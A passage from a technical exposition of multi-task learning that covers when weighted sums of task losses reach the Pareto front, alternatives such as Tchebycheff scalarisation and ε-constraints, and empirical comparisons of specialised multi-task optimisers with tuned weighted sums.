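Joint training on pooled data always uses positive weights, so on the parabolas it can never reach the endpoint of naive sequential training, though it can come close. A pool with 19 examples of task 2 for each example of task 1 would put the model at θ = 1.9, and a ratio of 199 to 1 would put it at 1.99.

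### Two tasks that no weighting can balance

For losses that are not convex, take the one-parameter model again, with a target output of 1 for task 1 and −1 for task 2, but use an error that levels off for large mistakes:

L₁(θ) = 1 − exp(−(θ − 1)²) and L₂(θ) = 1 − exp(−(θ + 1)²)

Each loss has a minimum value of zero and flattens out towards 1 as the parameter moves away from the minimiser. This is a one-parameter version of an example in Fonseca and Fleming's *An Overview of Evolutionary Algorithms in Multiobjective Optimization* (1995).

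| θ | L₁ | L₂ | L₁ + L₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.982 | 0 | 0.982 |
| −0.96 | 0.979 | 0.002 | 0.980 |
| −0.5 | 0.895 | 0.221 | 1.116 |
| 0 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 1.264 |
| 0.5 | 0.221 | 0.895 | 1.116 |
| 0.96 | 0.002 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.982 |

Between −1 and 1, moving right always lowers L₁ and raises L₂, so the whole interval is Pareto-optimal, including the balanced point θ = 0. But minimising the equally weighted sum gives a point near 0.96 or −0.96, where the sum is about 0.98, compared with 1.26 at θ = 0. The gradients cancel at θ = 0, so the point is Pareto-stationary, but it is a local maximum of the sum.

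No choice of weights puts the minimiser of the weighted sum between about −0.96 and 0.96, which leaves out about 96% of the Pareto set. A larger weight on task 1 moves the minimiser from about 0.96 towards 1, and a larger weight on task 2 moves it from about −0.96 towards −1. Joint training can therefore reach only points that do almost as badly on one task as training on the other task alone.

Naive sequential training on task 1 and then task 2 would end at θ = −1, with losses of 0.982 and 0. Joint training with equal weights would end with losses of 0.979 and 0.002, or the reverse, so having all the data at once would hardly improve on the sequential result. The losses would be far more balanced at θ = 0, but that point does not minimise any weighted sum of them.

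On a plot with L₁ and L₂ as the axes, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and lowering the sum moves the line towards the origin. The minimiser is where the line last touches the set of achievable losses. If the front curves towards the origin, as it does for the parabolas, lines with different slopes last touch it at different points along its length. If the front curves away from the origin, the line last touches the set near one of the front's ends, whatever its slope. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls a point on the front supported if a weighted sum can reach it, and unsupported otherwise.

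The same failure appears in other problems. Grasmair minimises x + y and 2 − x² − y² over a square with sides of length 1. All four edges of the square are Pareto-optimal, but weighted sums with positive weights reach only the corners. Lin and colleagues tried 100 random weightings on a synthetic problem with a bulging front, and the weighted sum could not cover the front.

De Weer and colleagues studied the design of load-bearing structures by computer. They found that each family of locally optimal designs has its own local front, and that the overall front is made up of segments of these. The overall front can therefore have dents and gaps even if each segment is smooth. Neural networks also have many local minima, so they could in principle have fronts of this kind, but this study of structures is not evidence that they do.

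### Rescaling a loss changes what weighted sums can reach

As with squared and absolute errors, replacing a task loss with a strictly increasing function of it leaves the Pareto set unchanged but can change the curvature of the Pareto front, and therefore which points weighted sums can reach.

In the two-well example, applying the strictly increasing function −ln(1 − L) to each loss gives (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)², which are convex. Weighted sums of these rescaled losses reach every point from −1 to 1, and equal weights give θ = 0. The rescaling changes only how we measure failure on each task, so the model and the Pareto set stay the same.

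Rescaling can also put Pareto-optimal points out of reach of weighted sums. If we take the fourth root of the parabolas θ² and (θ − 2)², the losses between 0 and 2 become √θ and √(2 − θ). Their sum is 2 at θ = 1 but only about 1.41 at either end, and weighted sums now reach only the two ends. Rescaling helps in Fonseca and Fleming's two-parameter version of the wells, where raising both losses to the ninth power turns the bulging front into a sagging one.

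To use this remedy, we have to know a suitable function, which is easy to find for a toy example but hard to find for a network. We also have to apply the function to the task's average loss. Applying it to the error on each example before averaging can change which of two models has the lower task loss, and so change the Pareto set.

### Minimising the largest weighted loss

A more general remedy is to keep the losses and stop adding them up. Tchebycheff scalarisation (also spelled Chebyshev) minimises the largest weighted loss:

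minimise over θ: maxₜ wₜ(Lₜ(θ) − zₜ)

Here zₜ is a reference value no higher than the lowest possible loss on task t. In the two-well example, with equal weights and z₁ = z₂ = 0, the minimiser is θ = 0, where the two losses are equal. Moving θ in either direction raises one of them, and therefore the maximum. Weights of about 0.8 and 0.2 move the minimiser to θ = 0.5.

Minimising the largest weighted term wₜ(Lₜ(θ) − zₜ) can reach every Pareto-optimal point θ*, whatever the shape of the front. If each zₜ is slightly below the lowest possible loss on task t, and each weight wₜ is proportional to 1/(Lₜ(θ*) − zₜ), then all the weighted terms are equal at θ*. Any setting with a smaller maximum would have a lower loss than θ* on every task, which is impossible because θ* is Pareto-optimal.

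If several settings tie for the smallest maximum, some of them may be dominated, because the maximum ignores every loss except the largest. A minimiser is therefore guaranteed only to be weakly Pareto-optimal. The maximum is also harder to optimise. Fonseca and Fleming point out that the minimum in their example lies on a sharp ridge, which is awkward for gradient methods. The slope comes only from the task that is currently worst, so training can jump back and forth between tasks.

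*Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) replaces the maximum with a differentiable approximation:

μ · ln Σₜ exp(wₜ(Lₜ(θ) − zₜ)/μ)

where μ > 0 controls the amount of smoothing. As μ shrinks, the expression approaches the true maximum. As μ grows, it behaves more and more like a weighted sum, apart from a constant, and the old problem returns. For the two wells with equal weights, the minimiser is still θ = 0 at μ = 0.1, but at μ = 1 it has moved back out towards the ends. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that in reinforcement learning, under certain conditions, the smooth version can find all the Pareto-optimal policies while excluding those that are only weakly Pareto-optimal. In the experiments of *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with several objectives, it was the most robust of the scalarisations tried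 on highly non-convex fronts. The reference values were unknown there and had to be estimated during training.

Subtracting these reference values from the losses does not move the minimiser of a weighted sum, but it can move the minimiser of a maximum a long way. Suppose noise in task 1's data adds 5 to its loss, so that L₁ = θ² + 5 and L₂ = (θ − 2)². L₁ is larger than L₂ between θ = 0 and θ = 2, so minimising the larger raw loss gives θ = 0 and ignores task 2. Subtracting each task's lowest possible loss first gives θ = 1. Wegel, So and colleagues (2025), in *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, scalarise excess losses for this reason.

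### Limiting the loss on the other tasks

The ε-constraint method minimises one task's loss and puts a ceiling on each of the others:

minimise Lᵢ(θ) subject to Lⱼ(θ) ≤ εⱼ for every other task j

In the two-well example, the limit L₁ ≤ 0.632 allows settings from θ = 0 to θ = 2, and the best of these for task 2 is θ = 0. Minimising Lᵢ with each limit set to Lⱼ(θ*) can reach any given Pareto-optimal point θ*, because a setting that met all the limits and had a lower Lᵢ would dominate θ*.

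Limits are easier to interpret than weights, and they suit sequential training, where a natural aim is to learn the new task while keeping the old losses below some level. But they can be hard to choose. If a limit is lower than the model can achieve, the problem has no solution, and if it is too high, it has no effect. Two limits that are each achievable can also be impossible to meet together. In the two-well example, a learner that has just reached zero loss on task 1 and allows no increase must stay at θ = 1, where it learns nothing about task 2.

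De Weer and colleagues compare this method with one due to Pascoletti and Serafini, which avoids impossible limits by letting all of them move together:

minimise t subject to Lₜₐₛₖ(θ) ≤ aₜₐₛₖ + t · rₜₐₛₖ for every task

The numbers in a give a starting point in the space of losses, the positive numbers in r give a direction, and t is how far the limits must move in that direction before some setting can meet them. Even a poorly chosen starting point leads to a weakly Pareto-optimal solution. In the structural design problems, this method worked despite dents, gaps and sharp bends in the front, whereas weighted sums and ε-constraints could crowd solutions into some parts of the front and leave other parts empty.

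### Randomising between two models

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, describe a different kind of remedy, which changes the set of available models. Train two models, θ and θ′, and for each input use the first with probability p and the second otherwise. The expected loss on every task is then

p · Lₜ(θ) + (1 − p) · Lₜ(θ′)

As p goes from 0 to 1, the expected losses move along the straight line between the two models' losses. Allowing such mixtures makes the set of achievable expected losses convex. By the supporting hyperplane argument, every point on the new front then minimises some weighted sum of the losses.

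In the two-well example, an equal mixture of θ = 1 and θ = −1 has expected losses of about (0.49, 0.49). Both are lower than the losses at θ = 0, which are (0.632, 0.632), so θ = 0 is no longer Pareto-optimal once randomised models are allowed. Randomising replaces the bulging part of the front with points that have lower losses.

The weights alone still do not determine the balance. At equal weights, the models near 0.96 and −0.96 have the same weighted sum, and so does every mixture of them, so someone has to choose p separately. The mixture is also balanced only on average. On any single input it behaves like one of the two specialists, and its loss is either almost zero or almost 1. That may be acceptable for a recommendation system that makes millions of small decisions, but much less so for a system that makes a few important ones. If the system can tell which task an input belongs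 to, it doesn't need to choose at random, because it can send each input to the right specialist.

Randomising between parameter settings gains nothing when the losses are convex. For example, an equal mixture of θ = 0 and θ = 2 on the parabolas has expected losses of (2, 2), while the single setting θ = 1 has losses of (1, 1).

### Weights are not preferences

Even where weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal point, the weights are a poor description of how much someone cares about each task. Suppose L₁ = 100θ² and L₂ = (θ − 2)². Someone who cares equally about both tasks might choose equal weights, which give θ ≈ 0.02 and losses of about (0.04, 3.92). Task 1's loss is then almost zero, while task 2's is barely below 4, its worst value on the Pareto front. To reach θ = 1, halfway between the two minimisers, task 2 needs 100 times the weight of task 1.

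The ratio of two weights expresses an exchange rate. At the minimiser, w₁/w₂ is the number of units of loss on task 2 that we would accept in return for a reduction of one unit on task 1. Miettinen cites a recommendation by Hobbs to read weights as rates at which someone is willing to trade, not as measures of importance. This reading is precise, but few people could say how much squared error on one task they would accept in return for a reduction of one unit of cross-entropy on another.

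Scaling the losses before weighting them helps. Miettinen describes one method, due to Steuer, that multiplies each loss by a factor inversely proportional to its range over the Pareto front. Here the ranges are 400 and 4, so the factors are in the ratio 1 to 100, and equal weights on the scaled losses give θ = 1. For a neural network, the ranges are unknown, and estimating them takes extra training runs.

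Scaling does not solve the problem of overlapping tasks. If we add a third task with the same loss as task 1 to the original parabolas, the minimiser under equal weights moves from θ = 1 to θ = 2/3. The model shifts towards task 1 although nobody decided that task 1 matters more. Nearly identical tasks have much the same effect, and a large collection of training tasks may contain many of them.

Evenly spaced weights also need not give evenly spaced trade-offs, a drawback that de Weck and Willcox put first in their list of the method's faults in an MIT lecture. With L₁ = 100θ² and L₂ = (θ − 2)², a weight of w on task 1 and 1 − w on task 2 gives

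θ = 2(1 − w)/(1 + 99w)

Eleven runs with w = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 produce one model at θ = 2 and ten models below θ = 0.17. The loss on task 2 is zero in the first run and above 3.3 in all the others. None of the runs finds a compromise between these values, even though the losses are convex and a weighted sum can reach every such compromise.

Jiang and colleagues correct the spacing by measuring how quickly the solution moves along the front as the weight changes. Let Φ(w) be the fraction of the front's length that the solution covers as the weight rises from 0 to w. Weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1 give evenly spaced points. For most problems Φ is unknown, so their method trains with a first set of weights, estimates Φ from the distances between the resulting loss vectors, chooses new weights, and repeats.

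"Evenly spaced" still depends on the units of the losses. In the example, L₁ runs from 0 to 400 and L₂ only from 0 to 4, so points at equal distances along the unscaled front are spaced almost entirely according to task 1. Fonseca and Fleming likewise point out that covering a Pareto front uniformly has a meaning only after someone has decided how to scale the objectives.

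## Whether weighted sums are enough for neural networks

The theorem that weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal point assumes convex losses, so it does not cover neural networks. A network may therefore have good trade-offs between its tasks that no weighted sum of the losses produces.

After Sener and Koltun's 2018 paper, researchers proposed many training methods meant to beat a weighted sum. In 2022, two groups tested the best-known ones and found that well-tuned weighted sums did just as well. A year later, Hu and colleagues proved that weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front in a simple kind of network. These results mostly concern different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to.

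### Specialised multi-task optimisers

The methods in dispute go by the name of specialised multi-task optimisers. Most of them compute a separate gradient for each task at every step and combine the gradients by some rule. Multiple-gradient descent (MGDA) is one of them. Another is PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020 as "gradient surgery". It treats two gradients as conflicting if their inner product is negative, and removes from each the part that points against the other:

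gᵢ ← gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ whenever gᵢ·gⱼ < 0

It then adds the results. For the earlier pair of gradients (4, 1) and (−1, 1), the inner product is −3. The first gradient becomes (2.5, 2.5) and the second becomes about (−0.29, 1.18), so their sum is about (2.21, 3.68). A small step against this sum lowers both losses, unlike a step against the plain sum.

The same PCGrad step equals 1.18g₁ + 2.5g₂, which is a weighted sum of the original gradients. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that every PCGrad step is a weighted sum of the task gradients. PCGrad reweights the task losses at every step, and with more than two tasks the weights are partly random.

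IMTL uses a direction that makes the same angle with every task's gradient. GradNorm adjusts the task weights to keep the gradients at similar sizes, and GradDrop randomly deletes gradient entries whose signs differ between tasks. Random loss weighting draws new weights at each step.

Some of the arguments for these methods don't depend on the shape of the front. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) gives a two-task example in which ordinary training on the combined loss got stuck from two of three starting points. One task's gradient dominated the other's, and the parameters jumped between the walls of a steep valley without moving along its floor. The paper's own method, CAGrad, converges to a minimum of the average loss, which is itself a weighted sum, so it is meant to help training reach that minimum rather than find points that no weighted sum specifies.

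### Equal weights with good regularisation

Kurin and colleagues compared MGDA, IMTL, PCGrad, GradDrop and two versions of random loss weighting with the plain sum of the task losses, where every weight is 1. They suspected that earlier studies had used too little regularisation (techniques that reduce overfitting) with the plain sum. They therefore tuned a penalty on large parameters for each method on some of the benchmarks, and used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

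The benchmarks covered four kinds of problem:

- Multi-MNIST has two tasks, recognising each of two overlapping handwritten digits.
- CelebA has 40 tasks, each predicting one attribute of a face in a photograph.
- Cityscapes asks a network to label the parts of a street scene and estimate their depth.
- Meta-World is a reinforcement learning benchmark, here with 10 or 50 simulated robot tasks.

No specialised method consistently beat the plain sum on any of them. PCGrad's average was slightly higher on the 50 robot tasks, but the difference was not significant. The plain sum was also much faster, because it needs only one gradient computation per step. On CelebA, PCGrad took about 35 times as long. On the 50 robot tasks, a run took roughly 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad, MGDA or GradDrop.

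This is good evidence against large, general gains from the specialised methods. It is weaker evidence that the methods are equivalent, since the CelebA comparison used three runs per method and confidence intervals can overlap even when there is a modest difference. It also provides little evidence about the Pareto front, because the Multi-MNIST and CelebA scores are averages over tasks, and on Cityscapes the researchers could select a different model from each training run for each metric. A method could reach a more balanced trade-off without scoring better on these measures.

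CelebA may have involved little trade-off between tasks. Without regularisation, the plain sum and most of the specialised methods quickly reduced every task's training loss towards its minimum. The network seems to have had enough capacity for all 40 tasks, in which case the Pareto front for the training losses was close to a single point. The methods differed mainly in how soon they began to overfit.

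Kurin and colleagues argue that specialised methods often help by acting as regularisers, though they offer this as only a partial explanation. MGDA can stop at any Pareto-stationary point, including points where the gradient of the summed loss is not zero, so it has some of the effect of stopping training early. On CelebA, the gradient of the summed loss late in training was largest for MGDA and IMTL, which fits this account. Replacing GradDrop's rule with one that ignored the signs of the gradients gave nearly the same results, which suggests that GradDrop did not work by resolving conflicts.

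### Tuned weights and translation models

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, also tuned the weights. They trained networks to translate from English into two languages at once, pairing French with Chinese, German or Romanian. They kept the main model small, at 120 million parameters, so that the two languages would compete for capacity.

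They set the weights by changing how often each language appeared in training. Nine shares of French, from 10% to 90%, each combined with six learning rates, gave 54 models per language pair. They compared the best of these with MGDA, GradNorm, PCGrad, IMTL and random loss weighting, all trained with the same batch size for the same number of steps.

For French with Chinese and French with German, the specialised methods reached only points on the curve that the weighted sums had already traced. In most runs, the task weights in these methods barely changed during training, so they behaved much like fixed weights.

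The Romanian data had about 610,000 examples, compared with 41 million for French. The training losses again showed a trade-off, but it disappeared on held-out text. There, fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best result for both languages, while the specialised methods settled near equal weights and did significantly worse.

Computing separate gradients also used resources that could have gone into a larger model. MGDA ran at 4.8 steps per second, compared with 11.5 for the weighted sum. A network four times as deep, trained with a weighted sum, still ran at 5.5 steps per second, and its whole trade-off curve was better than the small model's.

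On Cityscapes, weighted sums formed the Pareto front and the specialised methods fell well short of it. The weights mattered a great deal. The segmentation loss was about ten times the depth loss, and most of the best models gave segmentation a weight below 0.2. This conflicts with Kurin and colleagues' finding that equal weights are enough, although the specialised methods did not beat weighted sums in either paper.

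Poor tuning may explain why earlier papers reported gains over weighted sums. Xin and colleagues found that published average errors for MGDA on CelebA ranged from 8.25% to 10.82%. They also simulated studies that each tried only three learning rates. The choice of rates affected the best result six to seven times as much as the random seed did. A new method can therefore appear to beat a weighted sum by a wide margin only because the researchers tuned the weighted sum less carefully.

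For two tasks, this is strong evidence that sweeping the weights works in practice. The curves may still not be the true Pareto fronts, since every method might have missed the same better models. For 40 tasks, the paper reports average errors, which cannot show whether balanced trade-offs were missing.

### Narrow linear networks

Hu and colleagues asked whether weighted sums can reach the whole front in a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It has k regression tasks, which all use the same inputs X. A shared layer W turns each input into q numbers, called hidden units, and each task has its own output weights aᵢ, called its head. The loss on task i is

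Lᵢ = ‖XWaᵢ − yᵢ‖²

where yᵢ lists the desired outputs. The predictions are linear in the inputs, but the model multiplies two sets of parameters together, so the losses are not convex in them.

Let ŷᵢ be the best linear predictions for task i. The task's loss is then the sum of an excess loss, ‖XWaᵢ − ŷᵢ‖², and a remainder that no linear model can remove. If q ≥ k, each task can have its own hidden unit, so all the tasks can reach their optima at once. The Pareto front is then a single point, and minimising the weighted sum with any positive weights reaches it.

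This case has the hidden convexity that Jiang and colleagues rely on. The losses are convex in the products βᵢ = Waᵢ, and with q ≥ k these products can take any values. With q < k, all k products must lie in the same q-dimensional subspace. That constraint is not convex, and the tasks have to share the q dimensions, so a better fit to one can mean a worse fit to another.

Take q = 1. The hidden unit produces one number per training example, and scaling this list of numbers to length 1 gives a vector s. A head can only multiply s by a constant, and the best constant leaves

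excess loss on task i = ‖ŷᵢ‖² − (ŷᵢ·s)²

As s varies, the k inner products ŷᵢ·s trace out an ellipsoid. The losses depend only on the squares of these products, and squaring maps the parts of the ellipsoid with different signs into the same region. There are 2ᵏ sign patterns, but s and −s give the same losses, which leaves 2ᵏ⁻¹ surfaces of attainable losses, or four for three tasks. With q = k − 1, the network can represent every relevant direction except one, and the excess loss on each task is its squared inner product with the missing direction. This again gives 2ᵏ⁻¹ surfaces.

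Weighted sums fail where these surfaces cross. If a point on a smooth surface minimises a weighted sum, the slope of the surface at that point determines the ratios of the weights. Where two surfaces with different slopes meet, each requires different weights, so no single set of weights can select the point. Hu and colleagues call this gradient disagreement.

For example, suppose there are three tasks and one hidden unit, each ŷᵢ has length 1, and every pair has an inner product of −¼.

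| Model | Excess losses on the three tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Favours task 1 | 0.17, 0.79, 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Favours task 2 | 0.79, 0.17, 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Favours task 3 | 0.79, 0.79, 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Balanced | 0.64, 0.64, 0.64 | 0.64 |

The balanced model is Pareto-optimal and lies where three surfaces meet. Its weighted excess loss is 0.64 for any weights that add up to 1. Under the same weights, the other three models average 0.58, so at least one of them always has a lower weighted sum, and minimising a weighted sum never selects the balanced model. A sequential learner that matched joint training exactly on these tasks would not find it either.

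### When weighted sums reach the whole front

For q = 1, Hu and colleagues give a condition that determines whether such crossings stop weighted sums from reaching the whole front. Multiplying all of a task's targets by −1 doesn't change how well the network can fit them, because the task's head can change sign too. Weighted sums therefore reach the whole front if we can flip the signs of some tasks' best predictions so that no two of these predictions are negatively correlated.

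After the flips, the matrix of inner products of the best predictions must be doubly non-negative. This means it is positive semi-definite, as every matrix of inner products is, and has no negative entries. For q = k − 1, the inverse of the matrix must also be doubly non-negative.

Two tasks always pass, since flipping one of them removes a negative correlation, but three can fail. The example fails because all three pairs are negatively correlated, and flipping one task makes two pairs positive but leaves the third negative. The example still passes the test for q = 2, because every entry of the inverse matrix is positive (1.2 on the diagonal and 0.4 elsewhere). With two hidden units, weighted sums could therefore reach the whole front, and with three there would be no trade-off.

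The proof that the condition is sufficient needs no assumptions about the shape of the front, but the proof that it is necessary assumes that the front is connected and that a crossing point lies in its interior. For three tasks, Hu and colleagues prove necessity without these two assumptions. The whole analysis also assumes linearly independent best predictions, squared error and shared inputs, and it does not cover values of q strictly between 1 and k − 1.

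They argue that the condition rarely holds. If the best predictions are independent random draws from a distribution symmetric about the origin, the probability for q = 1 is 2^(−O(k²)), which shrinks extremely fast as tasks are added. A rough count explains the k². There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of tasks, and if the sign of each pair's correlation were an independent coin flip, the probability of passing would be

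2^(−(k−1)(k−2)/2)

This probability is 1/2 for three tasks, 1/64 for five, and about one in 69 billion for ten. Real tasks are not random draws, though. People usually train tasks together because they are related, and a collection of positively correlated tasks satisfies the condition whatever its size. The paper also gives a fast algorithm for checking the condition on a particular set of tasks.

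### The robot-arm experiment

Hu and colleagues tested the theory on SARCOS, a dataset with 40,000 training examples of robot-arm movements. Their network had one hidden unit and predicted three torques, or turning forces, from positions, velocities and accelerations. These three tasks do not meet the sign-flip condition.

They drew 100,000 random weightings and calculated the minimiser for each one directly from a matrix decomposition. The solutions clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, where the model does well on only one or two tasks, and left a large area in the middle empty. Poor training cannot explain this gap, because the minimisers were calculated directly. MGDA and Sener and Koltun's faster version of it both reached solutions in the empty area, with more balanced errors.

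The gradient methods were less reliable than this suggests. Hu and colleagues ran each one from 300 random starting points, but excluded every run with an error above 1 on any task. This left 198 runs of MGDA and 240 of the faster version. They had standardised the data, so a model that always output zero would have an error of 1, and about a third of the MGDA runs did worse than that on at least one task. Those runs were not Pareto-optimal, because setting the failing task's head to zero would have improved that task without affecting the others.

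Choosing at random between two weighted-sum solutions also produced losses that dominated those of both gradient methods. The experiment shows that a deterministic network can reach balanced points that weighted sums miss. But it offers little support for MGDA in particular, which gives the user no control over the balance it reaches. Hu and colleagues say they endorse no specific optimiser and expect none to work everywhere.

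### Whether the findings conflict

Some networks do have unreachable Pareto-optimal points, but the 2022 experiments could easily have missed them. The translation and Cityscapes experiments each had two tasks, too few for the failure that Hu and colleagues describe. The CelebA network had many tasks but apparently enough capacity for all of them, which resembles the case q ≥ k. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for a non-linear network with one hidden layer, where nk hidden units are enough to fit every training label exactly for n examples and k tasks.

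Hu and colleagues do not dispute the experiments of Xin and colleagues, but they object that the convex theorem cannot explain why weighted sums worked so well in modern networks. Spare capacity could plausibly explain some of the results, but not those for the translation models, which had a clear trade-off in their training losses.

How much the missing points matter depends on what the user wants. In the three-task example, the balanced model has an average excess loss about 10% higher than the others, so a weighted sum is enough for a user who cares only about the average. The missing points matter a lot to a user who needs acceptable performance on every task, but that user can minimise the largest weighted loss instead of using a specialised gradient method.

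### The cost of finding good weights

Even if good weights exist, finding them may take many training runs. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the search can matter on two driving datasets, NuScenes with two tasks and CityScapes with three. It scores each method by its average drop in performance compared with training a separate network for each task, so a negative score is an improvement.

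| Method | Drop on NuScenes | Drop on CityScapes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.14% | 10.62% |
| Best of 20 searched weightings | −0.44% | −1.42% |
| GradNorm | 1.07% | 12.11% |

The searched weights beat separate networks on both datasets, while equal weights did badly on CityScapes. This supports Xin and colleagues over Kurin and colleagues on the need to tune weights, although picking the best of 20 trials may slightly overstate the result. The search also took a lot of computing time. A training step on NuScenes took 0.45 seconds with a weighted sum and 1.16 seconds with MGDA, so 20 weighted-sum runs of equal length would need nearly eight times as much training time as one MGDA run. A specialised method that avoided most of the search could be worthwhile even if its results never passed the weighted-sum curve.

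Yang and colleagues also compared 19 weightings and found that the better ones gave the tasks gradients of similar size. The angle between the gradients did not distinguish good weights from bad, because multiplying a loss by a constant leaves the direction of its gradient unchanged. Their method, AutoScale, adjusts the weights early in a single run to balance measures such as gradient size, then keeps them fixed. It uses an idea from specialised optimisers to choose the weights for an ordinary weighted sum. They report that it consistently outperformed existing methods.

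*Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) also found that the methods differed mainly in how much searching they needed. In an experiment on reducing bias in predictions from census data, weighted sums and a method that searches for exact Pareto-optimal points produced similar fronts. The exact method covered much of the front with relatively few settings, while weighted sums needed more. The exact method's guarantee applied only to the training data.

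Comparisons also depend on the optimiser that turns gradients into parameter updates. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) finds this choice crucial and suggests that it may explain some disagreements between earlier studies. *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) reports that Muon, a newer general-purpose optimiser, handles several tasks well by itself. Adapting specialised methods to newer optimisers still brings further gains on most baselines, so the paper does not show that those methods are redundant.

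### Evidence from larger models

Training a language model to satisfy several human preferences, such as being helpful and harmless, raises the same question. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) argues for a multiple-gradient method, partly because fixed weights can miss balanced solutions. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports that changing the weights moved a language model irregularly along its trade-offs, and attributes this to the problem's non-convexity. Irregular movement is weak evidence that some points are unreachable, because evenly spaced weights can produce very uneven results even when the losses are convex, and noise in training can add to this. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gets better results than fixed weights by changing the weights during training, but how training schedules compare with fixed weights is a separate question.

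Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, train one network for all weightings instead of a separate network for each. Their method, MOSEL, draws random loss weights for each batch of data and feeds them to the later layers, while the earlier layers learn features that all the weightings share. After training, a user can choose a trade-off by changing the loss weights given to the network. Celik et al. report that MOSEL outperforms both ordinary single-loss training and specialised multi-task methods, using about as much computation as one ordinary run.

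MOSEL itself minimises a weighted sum or a smoothed maximum of the losses, so this result does not show that scalarisation is inadequate. The accompanying theorem guarantees only Pareto stationarity, and it assumes that the same shared layers are optimal for every weighting, which training on random weightings does not ensure.

### Learning the front from limited data

These results about reachability all concern losses the learner can compute, whereas the learner has to estimate the true front from a sample. Regularisation is the usual remedy for a small sample, but it can fail for trade-offs between tasks even when it works for each task separately.

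Wegel and colleagues, in *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions*, prove this for two linear regression tasks with d inputs each, of which only one affects the output. A penalty that favours models with few non-zero parameters works well on either task alone, with a squared error in the estimated parameters that grows like log d. For a weighted sum with both weights positive, no penalty of any form avoids a worst-case error that grows like d. The minimiser of the weighted sum is

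θ = (w₁Σ₁ + w₂Σ₂)⁻¹(w₁Σ₁β₁ + w₂Σ₂β₂)

where β₁ and β₂ are the true parameters of the tasks and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how their inputs vary together. Even if β₁ and β₂ have one non-zero entry each, the matrices can spread these over all d entries of θ. The paper's solution is to estimate the simple parts separately and combine them afterwards. Regularising a weighted sum, as Kurin and colleagues did successfully on their benchmarks, therefore comes with no general guarantee between the ends of the front.

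Unlabelled data can help with the combining step. In *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, Wegel and colleagues study tasks that simple models can solve separately but that need a more complex model for a good trade-off. With squared error or cross-entropy, the number of labelled examples needed depends only on the simple models. The learner fits one to each task, uses them to label the unlabelled inputs, and trains the complex model on the result. The unlabelled inputs also show which task each kind of input matters to most. But if the loss just counts classification mistakes, then in the worst case even unlimited unlabelled data and knowledge of the best classifier for each task don't reduce the number of labels needed.

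### Where the dispute stands

Weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal points. This is now standard theory, and *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* (2026) states it as background. Yang and colleagues accept this limitation but still build on weighted sums, citing several large experiments in which weighted sums matched or beat specialised methods.

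For a deep network with two tasks, a careful sweep of the weights is a strong baseline, and a new method should have to beat it with the same compute. The case for weighted sums is weaker when three or more tasks compete for limited capacity. Xin and colleagues swept the weights densely in non-linear networks, but mapped trade-offs between only two tasks at a time. Hu and colleagues mapped trade-offs among three tasks, but in a linear network with one hidden unit. A decisive test would sweep the weights densely for at least three competing tasks in a non-linear network, and check whether minimising the largest weighted loss finds balanced models that the sweep misses.

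## What a common minimiser is, and why tasks may lack one

The choice of loss weights matters only when the tasks have no common minimiser, meaning a single parameter setting that is best for every task. If they have one, minimising the weighted sum of the losses gives such a setting for any positive weights, even when the losses are not convex.

Let cₜ be the lowest possible loss on task t, and let Gₜ be the set of all parameter settings that reach it. A common minimiser is a setting that belongs to every one of these sets:

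θ* ∈ G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ … ∩ G_T

The tasks conflict if their sets of minimisers don't intersect, which depends a good deal on how large the sets are. In the one-parameter model with squared error, each task has one minimiser, so two tasks share a minimiser only by coincidence. With two parameters, a task with a loss such as (a + b − 2)² has a line of minimisers, and two such lines cross unless they are parallel.

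### Why the Pareto front shrinks to a point

Suppose θ* is a common minimiser. Any setting that is not a common minimiser has a loss above the minimum cₜ on at least one task t, and θ* is at least as good on all the others, so θ* dominates it. No setting dominates θ*, because it would need a loss below the minimum on some task. The Pareto set is therefore the set of common minimisers, and the Pareto front is the single point (c₁, …, c_T).

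A similar argument covers weighted sums. For any positive weights α₁, …, α_T and any setting θ,

α₁L₁(θ) + … + α_T L_T(θ) ≥ α₁c₁ + … + α_T c_T

and θ* reaches this lower bound. Another setting reaches it only if every one of its losses is at its minimum, since no loss can fall below its minimum to make up for one that is above it. Every positive weighting therefore has the same minimisers, namely the common ones. Peng and colleagues prove this result, which makes the sizes of the datasets irrelevant to where joint training can end, as long as training finds a global minimum.

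The inequality also gives a test for conflict. If the weighted sum has a minimum, the tasks conflict exactly when that minimum is above α₁c₁ + … + α_T c_T. For the parabolas θ² and (θ − 2)² with weights of ½, the minimum of the weighted sum is 1 and the minimum of each loss is 0, so the tasks conflict. The test is easy here, but finding a common solution can be computationally very hard in general.

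### Zero loss and nearly lowest loss

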